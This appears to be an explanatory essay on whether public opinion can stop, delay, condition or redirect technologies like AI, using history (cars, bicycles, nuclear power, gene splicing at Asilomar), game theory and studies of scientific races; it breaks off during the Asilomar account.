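# Whether public preferences can steer the direction of technologies such as AI and biotechnology

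## What it means for the public to steer a technology

New technologies change the lives of many people who had no say in making them. Scientists decide what to study, companies decide what to build and sell, and governments pay for some of the work and write rules for it. People outside these groups have voted, marched, boycotted products and answered pollsters to try to influence decisions about nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, human embryos and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Sociologists, economists and historians disagree about how much these efforts achieve.

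A common view is that public preferences achieve little, because prestige, money and consumer demand mostly determine how technology develops. Prestige is the standing that scientists, firms or nations gain by being first or best. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) note in *The future of AI is already written* that this timing helped determine who is remembered as the inventor. Money means the profit that firms and their investors expect. Consumer demand is what people buy or use because it is useful to them. A researcher, a firm and a buyer can each have a good reason to go ahead without asking what the technology will do to jobs, safety or the character of a society, so on this view it advances whatever people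 think of those wider effects.

When the economist Robin Hanson gave talks on a book about the future, listeners kept asking how such a future could come about if most people disliked it. Hanson answers in *No One Rules The World*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that coordination is hard, and that many people acting for their own local ends can produce a result that most of them dislike. In the past, he writes, "tech has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere has wanted it enough". Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation start-up Mechanize, make a narrower claim. They concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but argue that societies cannot forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. A ten-year delay would therefore count against Hanson's claim as he words it, but not against theirs.

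### What people say they want and what they buy

Public preference, as opposed to consumer demand, is what people show they want for a technology through polls, votes, organised protest or considered discussion. These channels carry different information. A poll reaches a cross-section of the public, but respondents give up nothing by answering. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) presents a poll of US adults on the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About half also thought it highly important that the government promote technological innovation, but respondents did not have to say how much innovation they would give up for a slower pace.

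A vote can bind a government, though usually on one narrow question. Protest shows how strongly some people feel but is a weaker guide to how many agree with them. In organised deliberation, a small group of citizens hears and discusses evidence before giving a view. This makes their opinions better informed, but the organisers choose the question and the timing. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report the criticism that such "invited" exercises stay at the margins, while others make the main commitments elsewhere and often earlier.

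What people buy can contradict all of this, even within one person. For example, in 2008 about 64% of Californian voters backed Proposition 2, a ballot measure to outlaw battery cages, a technology for producing eggs cheaply. Yet before the vote, cage-free and organic eggs together made up less than a tenth of the state's egg sales. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. It might have been an illusion, since some voters, such as vegans, buy no eggs.

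Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested whether people vote the way they shop, using real food and real money. Each participant first chose among a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional (caged) eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. Participants then voted, in groups of roughly five or fifty, on whether to ban the conventional cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop* that about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs then voted to ban such snacks.

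Ignorance explains a little of the gap, but even when the experimenters made clear which eggs were in each cookie, the vote for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free snacks' market share. Another explanation is that a ban changes far more than one purchase does, so people may sensibly vote for a rule they would not follow alone. If so, the gap should be wider in larger groups, but the experimenters found it was wider in smaller ones. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because fifty people are a poor stand-in for an electorate of millions. The remaining possibility is that people apply different standards in the two settings and are more public-minded when they vote and more selfish when they shop.

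Price matters too. Lusk (2018) estimated that if shoppers chose between otherwise identical eggs, the cage-free ones would take 64% of the market at no extra cost, 45% at 50 cents more a dozen and 33% at a dollar more. The first figure matches the vote for Proposition 2, perhaps by coincidence. In the cookie experiment, 22% to 43% of those who had bought a cookie, depending on the version of the test, bought nothing once a ban had removed the cheap option. Heavy use of a product therefore does not refute a poll in which its users object to it, but the poll does not show how much they would pay for the change they want.

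### Four ways to change a technology's course

Steering means changing a technology's course, and that can happen in four ways, each of which leaves different traces.

| Result | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Developers abandon the technology, or a country does without it | Someone had the means and a strong incentive to go ahead, and public objections account for the decision not to |
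| Delay | The technology arrives later than it otherwise would have | A gap between the actual date and the planned date, or the date in a similar place, that cost and technical trouble do not explain |
| Condition | The technology goes ahead under limits on its design, use or location | Products or practices that differ from the developers' own plans, or from what they sell where no such limits apply |
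| Redirect | Money and skilled people move to an alternative | Spending, hiring or output in the alternative rises after a public decision, by more than it does elsewhere |

The categories can overlap. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts three things as slowing AI down: reducing the general speed of progress, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The last is formally conditional, but it becomes a permanent stop if nobody ever meets the standard. Grace also warns against treating temporary delays as worthless, which makes the sceptical claim look stronger than it is. A ten-year delay can be long enough to find a flaw or build an alternative.

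The research group AI Impacts has proposed a demanding test for when a technology counts as having been stopped. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The test rightly excludes a firm that drops a product because customers do not want it. Taken literally, though, it would also miss much of what the public can do. Protesters and voters often work by making a project expensive, for example through a lawsuit or a stricter licence, and a company that then withdraws will describe its decision as commercial. To judge whether the public was responsible, one has to trace the cost back to whoever imposed it.

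All this evidence depends on a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. One is the electric car, which in the 1900s had as large a share of the US market as petrol cars. Maas writes that it lost that share because buyers came to see the petrol engine as more masculine and better suited to touring. An obvious rival explanation is that the batteries of the time could not compete, in which case electric cars would have declined even without the petrol engine's masculine image. Another of Maas's cases is the mechanised sawmill, which English investors avoided for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned it, so public preference need not have played any part in the delay.

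People can also make the opposite error. Histories give less attention to weapons that were never built, and Maas argues that people looking back too readily assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. The best available remedy is to compare places with similar resources but different public opinion, or to look for plans that developers wrote down before the opposition began. Neither method fully isolates the effect of public opinion, because countries also differ in other ways and companies announce some plans that they would have dropped anyway.

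*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws lessons from AI Impacts' studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The benefits at stake ran to hundreds of billions of dollars or more. But much of that value would have gone to society at large, in better health for example, and no single company could have collected it, so there was less commercial pressure for the public to overcome. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

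### Developing a technology and deploying it

Developing a technology means doing the research and engineering that make it work, or work better. Deploying it means putting it to use outside the laboratory. Most people encounter a technology only once it is deployed, as a building in their district or a product in a shop, and most of the public's tools apply at that stage. A ban on sales leaves researchers free to continue their work, though it may still affect development.

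Public opposition that slows the building of a technology can also keep its cost high, because makers learn by building. For many technologies, cost follows a power law. If the first unit costs C, the nth costs C × n^(−b), where b measures how fast the makers learn. Every doubling of the total built lowers the cost by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is 20%. If an industry stops at 4 plants when it would have gone on to 64, it misses four doublings, and a plant costs about 2.4 times what it would have cost after them. Korzekwa thinks something like this happened to nuclear power. Costs fell with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition raised the cost of building. Fewer new plants also meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, which made further building less attractive.

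Opposition to research can also block the evidence that would answer it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments have objected that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Concern for prestige also held back geoengineering research for a time, because the subject was taboo among climate scientists. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa is unsure how far the link between deployment and development holds for AI, since developers may be able to progress towards dangerous systems while deploying very little.

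### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing also limits the public's ability to steer a technology. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what those harms are or will be and still be able to change the technology. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow", because other technologies have developed around it and many of them would have to change too.

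Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. Later generations could see these problems but found them very hard to change.

The British public of the time objected to the dust that cars raised. In Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, an official of the motorists' own associations named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the motor car. Hansard (1906) records that in July 1906 a member of Parliament asked the government what it would do about the danger to health and damage to property from dust, and the minister replied that he had passed such complaints to the Royal Commission. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, the commission's recommendations included a limit of 12 miles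 an hour where caution was necessary, an end to the general limit of 20 for light cars, and better-made roads, which would throw up less dust. People had noticed a real harm early and officials had listened, but dust was a small part of what cars would go on to do, and better roads presumably made driving more attractive.

Collingridge advised that, since prediction fails, people should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and that it is easier to change course with a system of many small units than with a few very large ones. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that early on, when it would help most, nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. An observer in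 1990 could forecast the consequences of electric cars far better than an observer in 1908 could forecast those of the car. That seems right, and it means that the public's chance to steer a new technology depends partly on how closely it resembles something people already know.

Collingridge assumed that a young technology could develop in more than one direction. Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own logic, or competition between those who develop and use it, largely sets its course, and that society adapts to the result. The social construction of technology, an approach introduced by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker in the 1980s, holds that social groups decide which of several possible designs and directions wins. On this view, a design that looks inevitable in hindsight once had rivals, and other groups could have made one of them win. Technology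 and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that determinism has real consequences when influential people believe it, even if it is false. For example, ministers have little reason to try to stop a technology if they believe it can't be stopped.

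## Arguments that technology advances whatever the public wants, and the replies

Some arguments that the public has little say over technology imply that nobody can prevent an invention. Others imply only that most people, firms and governments will not make the sacrifices that holding back requires, which is a weaker claim and easier to test.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Ogburn thought of culture as a stock of tools, materials and ideas that grows over time. Allport (1924), in *Social Change*, summarised the idea that this stock gives inventors what they need, and so makes inventions possible and "in fact inevitable". The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that scientific discoveries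 are normally made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought many apparent exceptions were cases in which others working towards the same discovery heard it had been made and stopped.

From this, Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover the "tech tree", the branching order in which each technology makes others possible, rather than choose it. Every technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. Once the earlier ones exist, they argue, somebody will soon take the next step, whether or not any particular person does. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Whole societies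 converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

If they are right, stopping one inventor achieves little. It is hard to measure how often a second inventor is close behind, because the losers of a race usually leave no record. An exception is structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules such as proteins. Its journals require scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, so the archive also holds the work of teams that a rival beat at the last moment. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The true share of duplicated work must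 be higher, since this count leaves out most teams that lost earlier, but 5% is still far below what would be expected if several teams independently made every discovery.

Frequent duplication would not prove inevitability either. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton merged Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue with similar lists, reaching 1,546 cases, and found a pattern that made inventors look interchangeable, almost random. But if inventions are made at random, some possible ones will be missed. Suppose that inventors work independently and that each possible invention is made by chance an average of m times in a given period. The probability that exactly k people make it is then e^(−m) × m^k / k!, the Poisson distribution. If m is 1, two or more people make 26% of the possible inventions, one person makes 37%, and nobody makes the other 37%. About four in ten of the inventions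 that do appear have several inventors, enough to fill a long catalogue, even though more than a third of the possible inventions have not appeared. For an invention to be 99% certain within the period, m would have to be about 4.6, and then some 95% of inventions would be multiples. An invention that nobody makes in one decade may still come in the next, so simultaneous invention is better evidence that a technology will arrive eventually than that it will arrive on any particular date.

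The evidence from whole societies is also more mixed than the Aztec example suggests. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had a paved road more than sixty miles long. The Incas carried cargo on the backs of llamas. Drago thinks llamas could have pulled carts, though carts probably wouldn't have been much use on mountain roads with flights of steps. Romans made a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it helped them much less than it helped printers of the Latin alphabet because they had to cast thousands of characters.

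Maas, in *No True Scotland*, adds Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that managed without writing, and the stick charts that Pacific islanders used for navigation. Determinists may answer that such societies were not proper technological civilisations. Maas replies that this is circular if a "civilisation" means a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, because every civilisation then has them by definition. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a better answer, which was that the path of technology became more predictable once capitalism rewarded efficiency everywhere. Maas doubts that history can be divided so neatly, since historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. But a weaker version of Heilbroner's point still holds, because a society that had no contact with its competitors could do without the cart for a very long time, and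 few societies are that isolated now.

These examples are also limited evidence about public preference, because accidents can shape a technology's path without anyone having chosen it. There is no sign, for instance, that the Maya public considered carts and rejected them. The economist Matt Clancy takes a middle position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He argues that early leads, often won by luck, tend to grow, so policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies. But he thinks the major ones tend to appear sooner or later in some form. Timing and details may be most of what matters to a public that wants a delay or a safer design.

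### Autonomy and momentum

Some writers have described technology as a force with its own direction. In the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about *la technique*, his term for all methods that people adopt for their efficiency, in offices and governments as well as in factories. Ellul thought that people still make choices, but under such pressure to take the most efficient option that the result is rarely in doubt. In the 1970s, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about "autonomous technology". Winner thought that people adjust their goals to suit their tools, and that societies drift from one unintended consequence to the next without anyone deciding where to go.

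The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a later generation of scholars criticized this view. When they studied how engineers and firms had made decisions, they found people with interests and ideas, and no separate force called technology driving them. This is a fair objection to the way Ellul and Winner wrote, but it doesn't explain away the experience they described, in which people find they cannot change a system that nobody seems to control.

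The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the growing resistance of a technical system to change as money, skills, laws and habits build up around it. He developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. During the First World War, chemists at the firm BASF became expert in making ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the war the firm had costly plants and a large staff with rare skills, and its managers looked for new uses for them, first in making methanol and then in making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to sell in an open market, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had by then joined, obtained a price guarantee from the Nazi government. Nobody had planned this outcome in 1913, but each step made the next one easier to justify.

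Some of this resistance comes from money already spent on the old system. Suppose an old system costs 6 a year to run and a new one costs 4, and construction adds 3 a year to either. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new system, at 7 a year instead of 9. But if the old system is already built, its construction money can't be recovered, so the choice is between 6 a year for the old system and 7 for the new one. A public that wants the new system must pay the extra 1 a year or wait until the old equipment wears out. This kind of momentum makes change more expensive but not impossible. Skills and habits can add to the expense in ways that are harder to measure.

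Hughes's account also leaves room for social choice while a technology is young, the same period Collingridge identified. The best-known study of that period is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, in which they asked why the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s gave way to the modern one with two equal wheels. They argued that people at the time disagreed about what a bicycle was for, contrary to the usual story that engineers gradually found the best design. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men saw it as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Each group had its own problems with the bicycle, and each problem suggested different solutions, so designers produced many different machines.

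The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement could end. Its makers presented it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a track. Then riders using it began to win. The tyre now offered racers speed, which they did care about, and their objections faded. Pinch and Bijker say the modern bicycle design settled over the two decades from 1879.

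The bicycle study is strong evidence against the idea that a young technology can take only one form. It is weaker evidence that the public can steer technology, because the people who shaped the design were mostly riders and makers, whose influence came through consumer demand. And the tyre won because it was faster, as a determinist would expect. Winner later complained that such studies neglect people who are affected by a technology but have no voice in its design. A pedestrian who wanted fewer bicycles on the road had much less influence than a racer who wanted a faster one.

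### Competition between groups

In a 2015 article, Dafoe tried to explain why history looks so orderly from a distance if individual decisions are as open as the bicycle study suggests. He argued that military and economic competition weeds out the alternatives, a view he called military-economic adaptationism. As he told 80,000 Hours, a technology only opens the door, "and it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too, or lose land, customers or people to its rival. Such defeats may be rare, because governments and firms see the danger and copy their rivals in advance.

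On this account, technological determinism holds better at large scales than at small ones. Competition may determine whether a country has electricity but leave its people free to decide what the pylons look like. Dafoe observes that scholars who study single decisions tend to conclude that people choose how technology develops, while scholars who study centuries tend to conclude that they do not. He thinks both can be right about what they study, and compares them to scientists who explain the movement of water by the wind when they study ripples and by the Moon when they study tides.

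Dafoe's main example is Japan. From the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out and brought gunmaking under central control. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in smaller numbers, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese lost the technology of firearms. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind those of Europe and America. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steam-powered warships, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

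The example illustrates Dafoe's mechanism well because the outside pressure is easy to see. It also shows that competition can take a long time to force a change, since Japan's rulers, partly protected by the sea, kept to their course for more than two hundred years. Britain is a milder case, which Dafoe takes from Hughes. Its towns kept small local electricity systems, which suited British ideas of local government, until the cost became too great. Parliament approved a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the weakness of the local systems.

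A society's freedom under this mechanism depends on how large an advantage the technology gives, how quickly it does so, and whether any rival is able and willing to use it, all of which vary a great deal. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he thinks appeals to national security still influence governments. Competition also selects only for what helps a group compete, so it gives a country little reason to prefer a dangerous factory to a safe one that produces as much at the same cost.

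### A race between two developers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how competition can produce an outcome that no competitor wants. Suppose that developers A and B can each hold back from a risky technology or go ahead. The table shows how much each developer values each result.

| | B holds | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
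| **A goes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going ahead whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. B faces the same choice. Both therefore go ahead and get 2 each, although both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each. Persuading A that mutual restraint is better doesn't change A's choice, because A already believes it.

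A penalty for going ahead, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers, can change the result. If both developers face a penalty above 2, holding is the better choice for each, whatever the other does. With a penalty of 2.5, a developer that goes ahead alone gets 1.5 instead of 4, and if both go ahead, each gets −0.5.

A penalty between 1 and 2 leaves two stable outcomes, one where both developers hold and one where both go, because each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the penalty is 1.5, a developer gets 3 by holding and 2.5 by going when the other holds, but 0 by holding and 0.5 by going when the other goes. If p is the penalty and q is the probability that the other developer holds, holding is better on average when q is greater than 2 − p. At a penalty of 1.1, a developer must be more than 90% confident that the other will hold, but at 1.9 just over 10% is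 enough. A moderate law may therefore work only when developers can inspect each other's work.

If voters in A's country impose a penalty of 2.5 and B's country imposes none, A holds and B goes alone. B collects 4 and A gets 0, the worst result in the table. The voters have steered their own developer without stopping the technology, and A can truthfully say that their law has helped a rival. This is the argument that firms and ministers most often make against acting first. It is weaker if the penalty also applies to foreign developers. A country with a large market can ban all sales of the technology there, which penalizes B too.

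The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. If the developers face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to go ahead permanently once the other does. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to sustain restraint if each developer can see what the other did and gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. The threat fails if a single lead would decide the contest, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate. Restraint is also harder with more developers. If all five rivals must hold back, and each independently does so with a probability of 90%, the chance that all five do is 59%.

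The payoffs can also change. If going alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, mutual restraint would be stable without any penalty, so the need for a penalty depends partly on the size of the gain from being first.

### The race for priority in science

For scientists, much of that prize is prestige, because they usually cannot sell a basic discovery. The credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first. A scientist who holds back out of concern for the consequences gives up that credit and, if a rival is close behind, may not prevent the discovery. On this argument, even a scientist who shares the public's worries has good reason to carry on.

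Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied what this competition does to research, again using the Protein Data Bank. In their model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. More time makes the work better but increases the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects in the model attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them the most. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from facts known before the project began, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

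Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, since important proteins might be harder to work on, and found that it made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide range of proteins and which care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, against more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The drop in quality for promising proteins was smaller in these groups, as expected if racing is the cause. Other teams later repaired most of the poor work, but usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, based on $120,000 a structure.

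The penalty for coming second is smaller than scientists think. Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, or about 44% of the pair's combined total. Structural biologists who answered a survey expected to lose 59% of their citations. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). In terms of the race example, these scientists behave as if they overvalue going alone and undervalue holding alone.

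Institutions can also change the actual penalty for being scooped. Some journals now consider scooped papers during a grace period. The structural genomics groups are an even clearer example, because a government paid scientists to work under different incentives and they did more careful work. Clancy likewise reads the study as evidence that prestige need not lead to hasty research if funders reward something else.

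Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that funders and journals have considerable influence over the speed and care of research. It doesn't show what scientists would do if the public wanted them to stop, because hardly anyone objects to knowing the shape of a protein, and the structural genomics groups were still trying to find as many shapes as they could.

### The substitutes test

Opponents of determinism often point out that several countries have turned away from nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was an easy case. People can restrain a technology when a substitute does much the same job at a similar cost, and a country without reactors can burn coal or gas or build dams. They argue that the true test is a technology whose capabilities nothing else can match, such as nuclear weapons. These are so much more powerful than conventional weapons that many countries built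 and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

They give other examples of failed control. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in access for official eavesdropping, but the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They concede that human cloning looks like an exception, but they think it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their full test is therefore that a society can forgo a technology only if a good substitute exists, or if the advantage is small or slow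 to arrive.

None of these failed controls was an attempt by the public to stop a technology it disliked. The monarchs wanted to control what their subjects read, and Britain wanted to keep a lead over its competitors. In the case of encryption, the public opposed the government's control. A 1994 poll for Time and CNN found that 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper Chip after hearing what it was. All three cases also involved knowledge that people could easily copy and carry across a border, so they are a poor guide to technologies that need rare materials or very large buildings.

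Drago's more basic objection is that nobody could prove the claim wrong. If people develop a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if people do without it, they can say that it did not. Nuclear weapons show how this might happen. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Dozens of countries that could afford them have none, which looks like restraint with an irreplaceable technology. A defender of the claim could answer that many of these countries are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, so the alliance is a substitute for having their own. That may well be true, but if an alliance counts as a substitute, almost anything could. The claim also holds better for humanity as a whole, which did build the bomb, than for the individual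 countries in which people vote.

The test is still useful if researchers apply it before looking at what happened to a technology. They can ask what people would have used instead, how much worse or more expensive it would have been, and how soon a rival would have gained from going ahead. If countries turn out to have given up technologies when the alternative was much worse or more expensive and a rival would soon have gained, the claim is wrong. Maas's collection of about 160 candidate cases of delayed and abandoned technologies would be a place to start, although many of them still need proper study.

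The available substitutes can also change. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments and investors funded long before it could compete with fossil fuels. If public money can create a substitute, people may be able to give up a technology in twenty years even if nobody can do without it now. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of substitutes as a fact that voters must accept, and they are right in the short term.

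Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago co-founded a start-up, Workshop Labs, and calls for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He asks why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if its goal is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues' answer is that people can still choose whether to hasten the result. But this is a large concession, because if a few engineers can bring full automation forward, then a few who refuse, or a law that slows engineers down, can presumably delay it.

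### Whether early public debate does harm

Robin Hanson, who holds that nobody is in charge of where technology goes, also argues against voter foresight. In this separate argument, he assumes that the public can block a technology and worries that it will. He argues that when people debate a technology decades before it exists, they have no practical experience of it to discuss. They use it to express grand positions on the family, inequality or the nation, which usually gets in the way of useful applications. When a technology arrives without warning, people ask whether they would like to use it. Hanson thinks the contraceptive pill and the web benefited from arriving this way, while early debate harmed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He adds that the most serious market failure in new technology is that developers have too little incentive to create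 it, and that public alarm makes that problem worse.

Hanson claims that people judge a technology least well early on, while it is still easy to change. This is almost the reverse of the usual advice, which is to involve the public at that stage. His claim is somewhat plausible, because people who have never encountered a technology can only imagine its effects, and frightening effects are easier to imagine than dull, useful ones.

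The examples support Hanson less well than they first appear to. The pill was not a surprise, since Margaret Sanger had campaigned for birth control for decades before she helped find money for the research. Contraception was also already a symbolic battleground of the kind he describes. Connecticut banned married couples from using contraceptives until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1965, and Japan did not approve the low-dose pill until 1999. Yet American women took up the pill very quickly. IVF went through the early debate that Hanson regrets and has since led to millions of births. Nanotechnology attracted warnings about self-replicating machines from the 1980s onwards, but by 2005 the US government was spending more than a billion dollars a year on it.

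The web fits Hanson's description better. He writes that if people had seen thirty years in advance how readily users would give up their privacy, they might have blocked the web or regulated it more heavily, and he thinks this would have left them worse off. Someone who cares more about privacy could use the same example to argue for foresight, because rules on personal data would have been easier to introduce before companies had built their businesses on collecting it.

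Foresight can also lead people to add a technology instead of blocking one. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have developed before the car and had ready when cars began to spread, instead of decades later. He warns that such chances are hard to spot, because one has to know which technologies are within reach and predict what each will lead to, and both kinds of forecast often fail. Dafoe has experts and funders in mind more than voters, so his example does not refute Hanson, but it does show that a ban on early discussion could delay useful inventions.

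Comparing the pill and the web with genetic engineering is also difficult because people are more likely to argue in advance about technologies that seem dangerous or strange, and such technologies might meet more resistance even if the argument began late. Separating the effect of early debate from the effect of the technology itself would require pairs of technologies with similar risks, where the public discussed one long in advance and the other only when it arrived, and Hanson offers no such pairs.

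## Gene splicing in the 1970s: a city council and a scientific race

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to move genes between unrelated species. The technique, which they called recombinant DNA and newspapers called gene splicing, relies on enzymes that cut and join DNA. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence appears and leaves ends that stick to those of any other DNA it has cut. A biologist can use it to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, then insert a gene from a frog or a human and seal the ring again. A bacterium that takes up the ring copies the new gene every time it divides. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the protein the gene codes for, such as insulin.

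In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor in New York that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in some animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the teacher, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to combine SV40 with a plasmid, but she destroyed the result instead of putting it into bacteria. She later said that society, not scientists, should decide whether such a discovery was for its benefit.

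Berg's group lost the race to be first as a result. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the easier method to copy spliced genes in bacteria. They then did the same with frog DNA, together with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns, so Pollack's objection affected which experiments came first, even though another group overtook Berg's, as a determinist would expect.

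### Asilomar and the absent public

In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One was making bacteria resistant to antibiotics that their species did not already resist, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. Four months later, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique.

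In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes a gathering of mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. David Baltimore, also of MIT, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes an open letter to the participants from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, which argued that nobody should make such decisions "without public participation".

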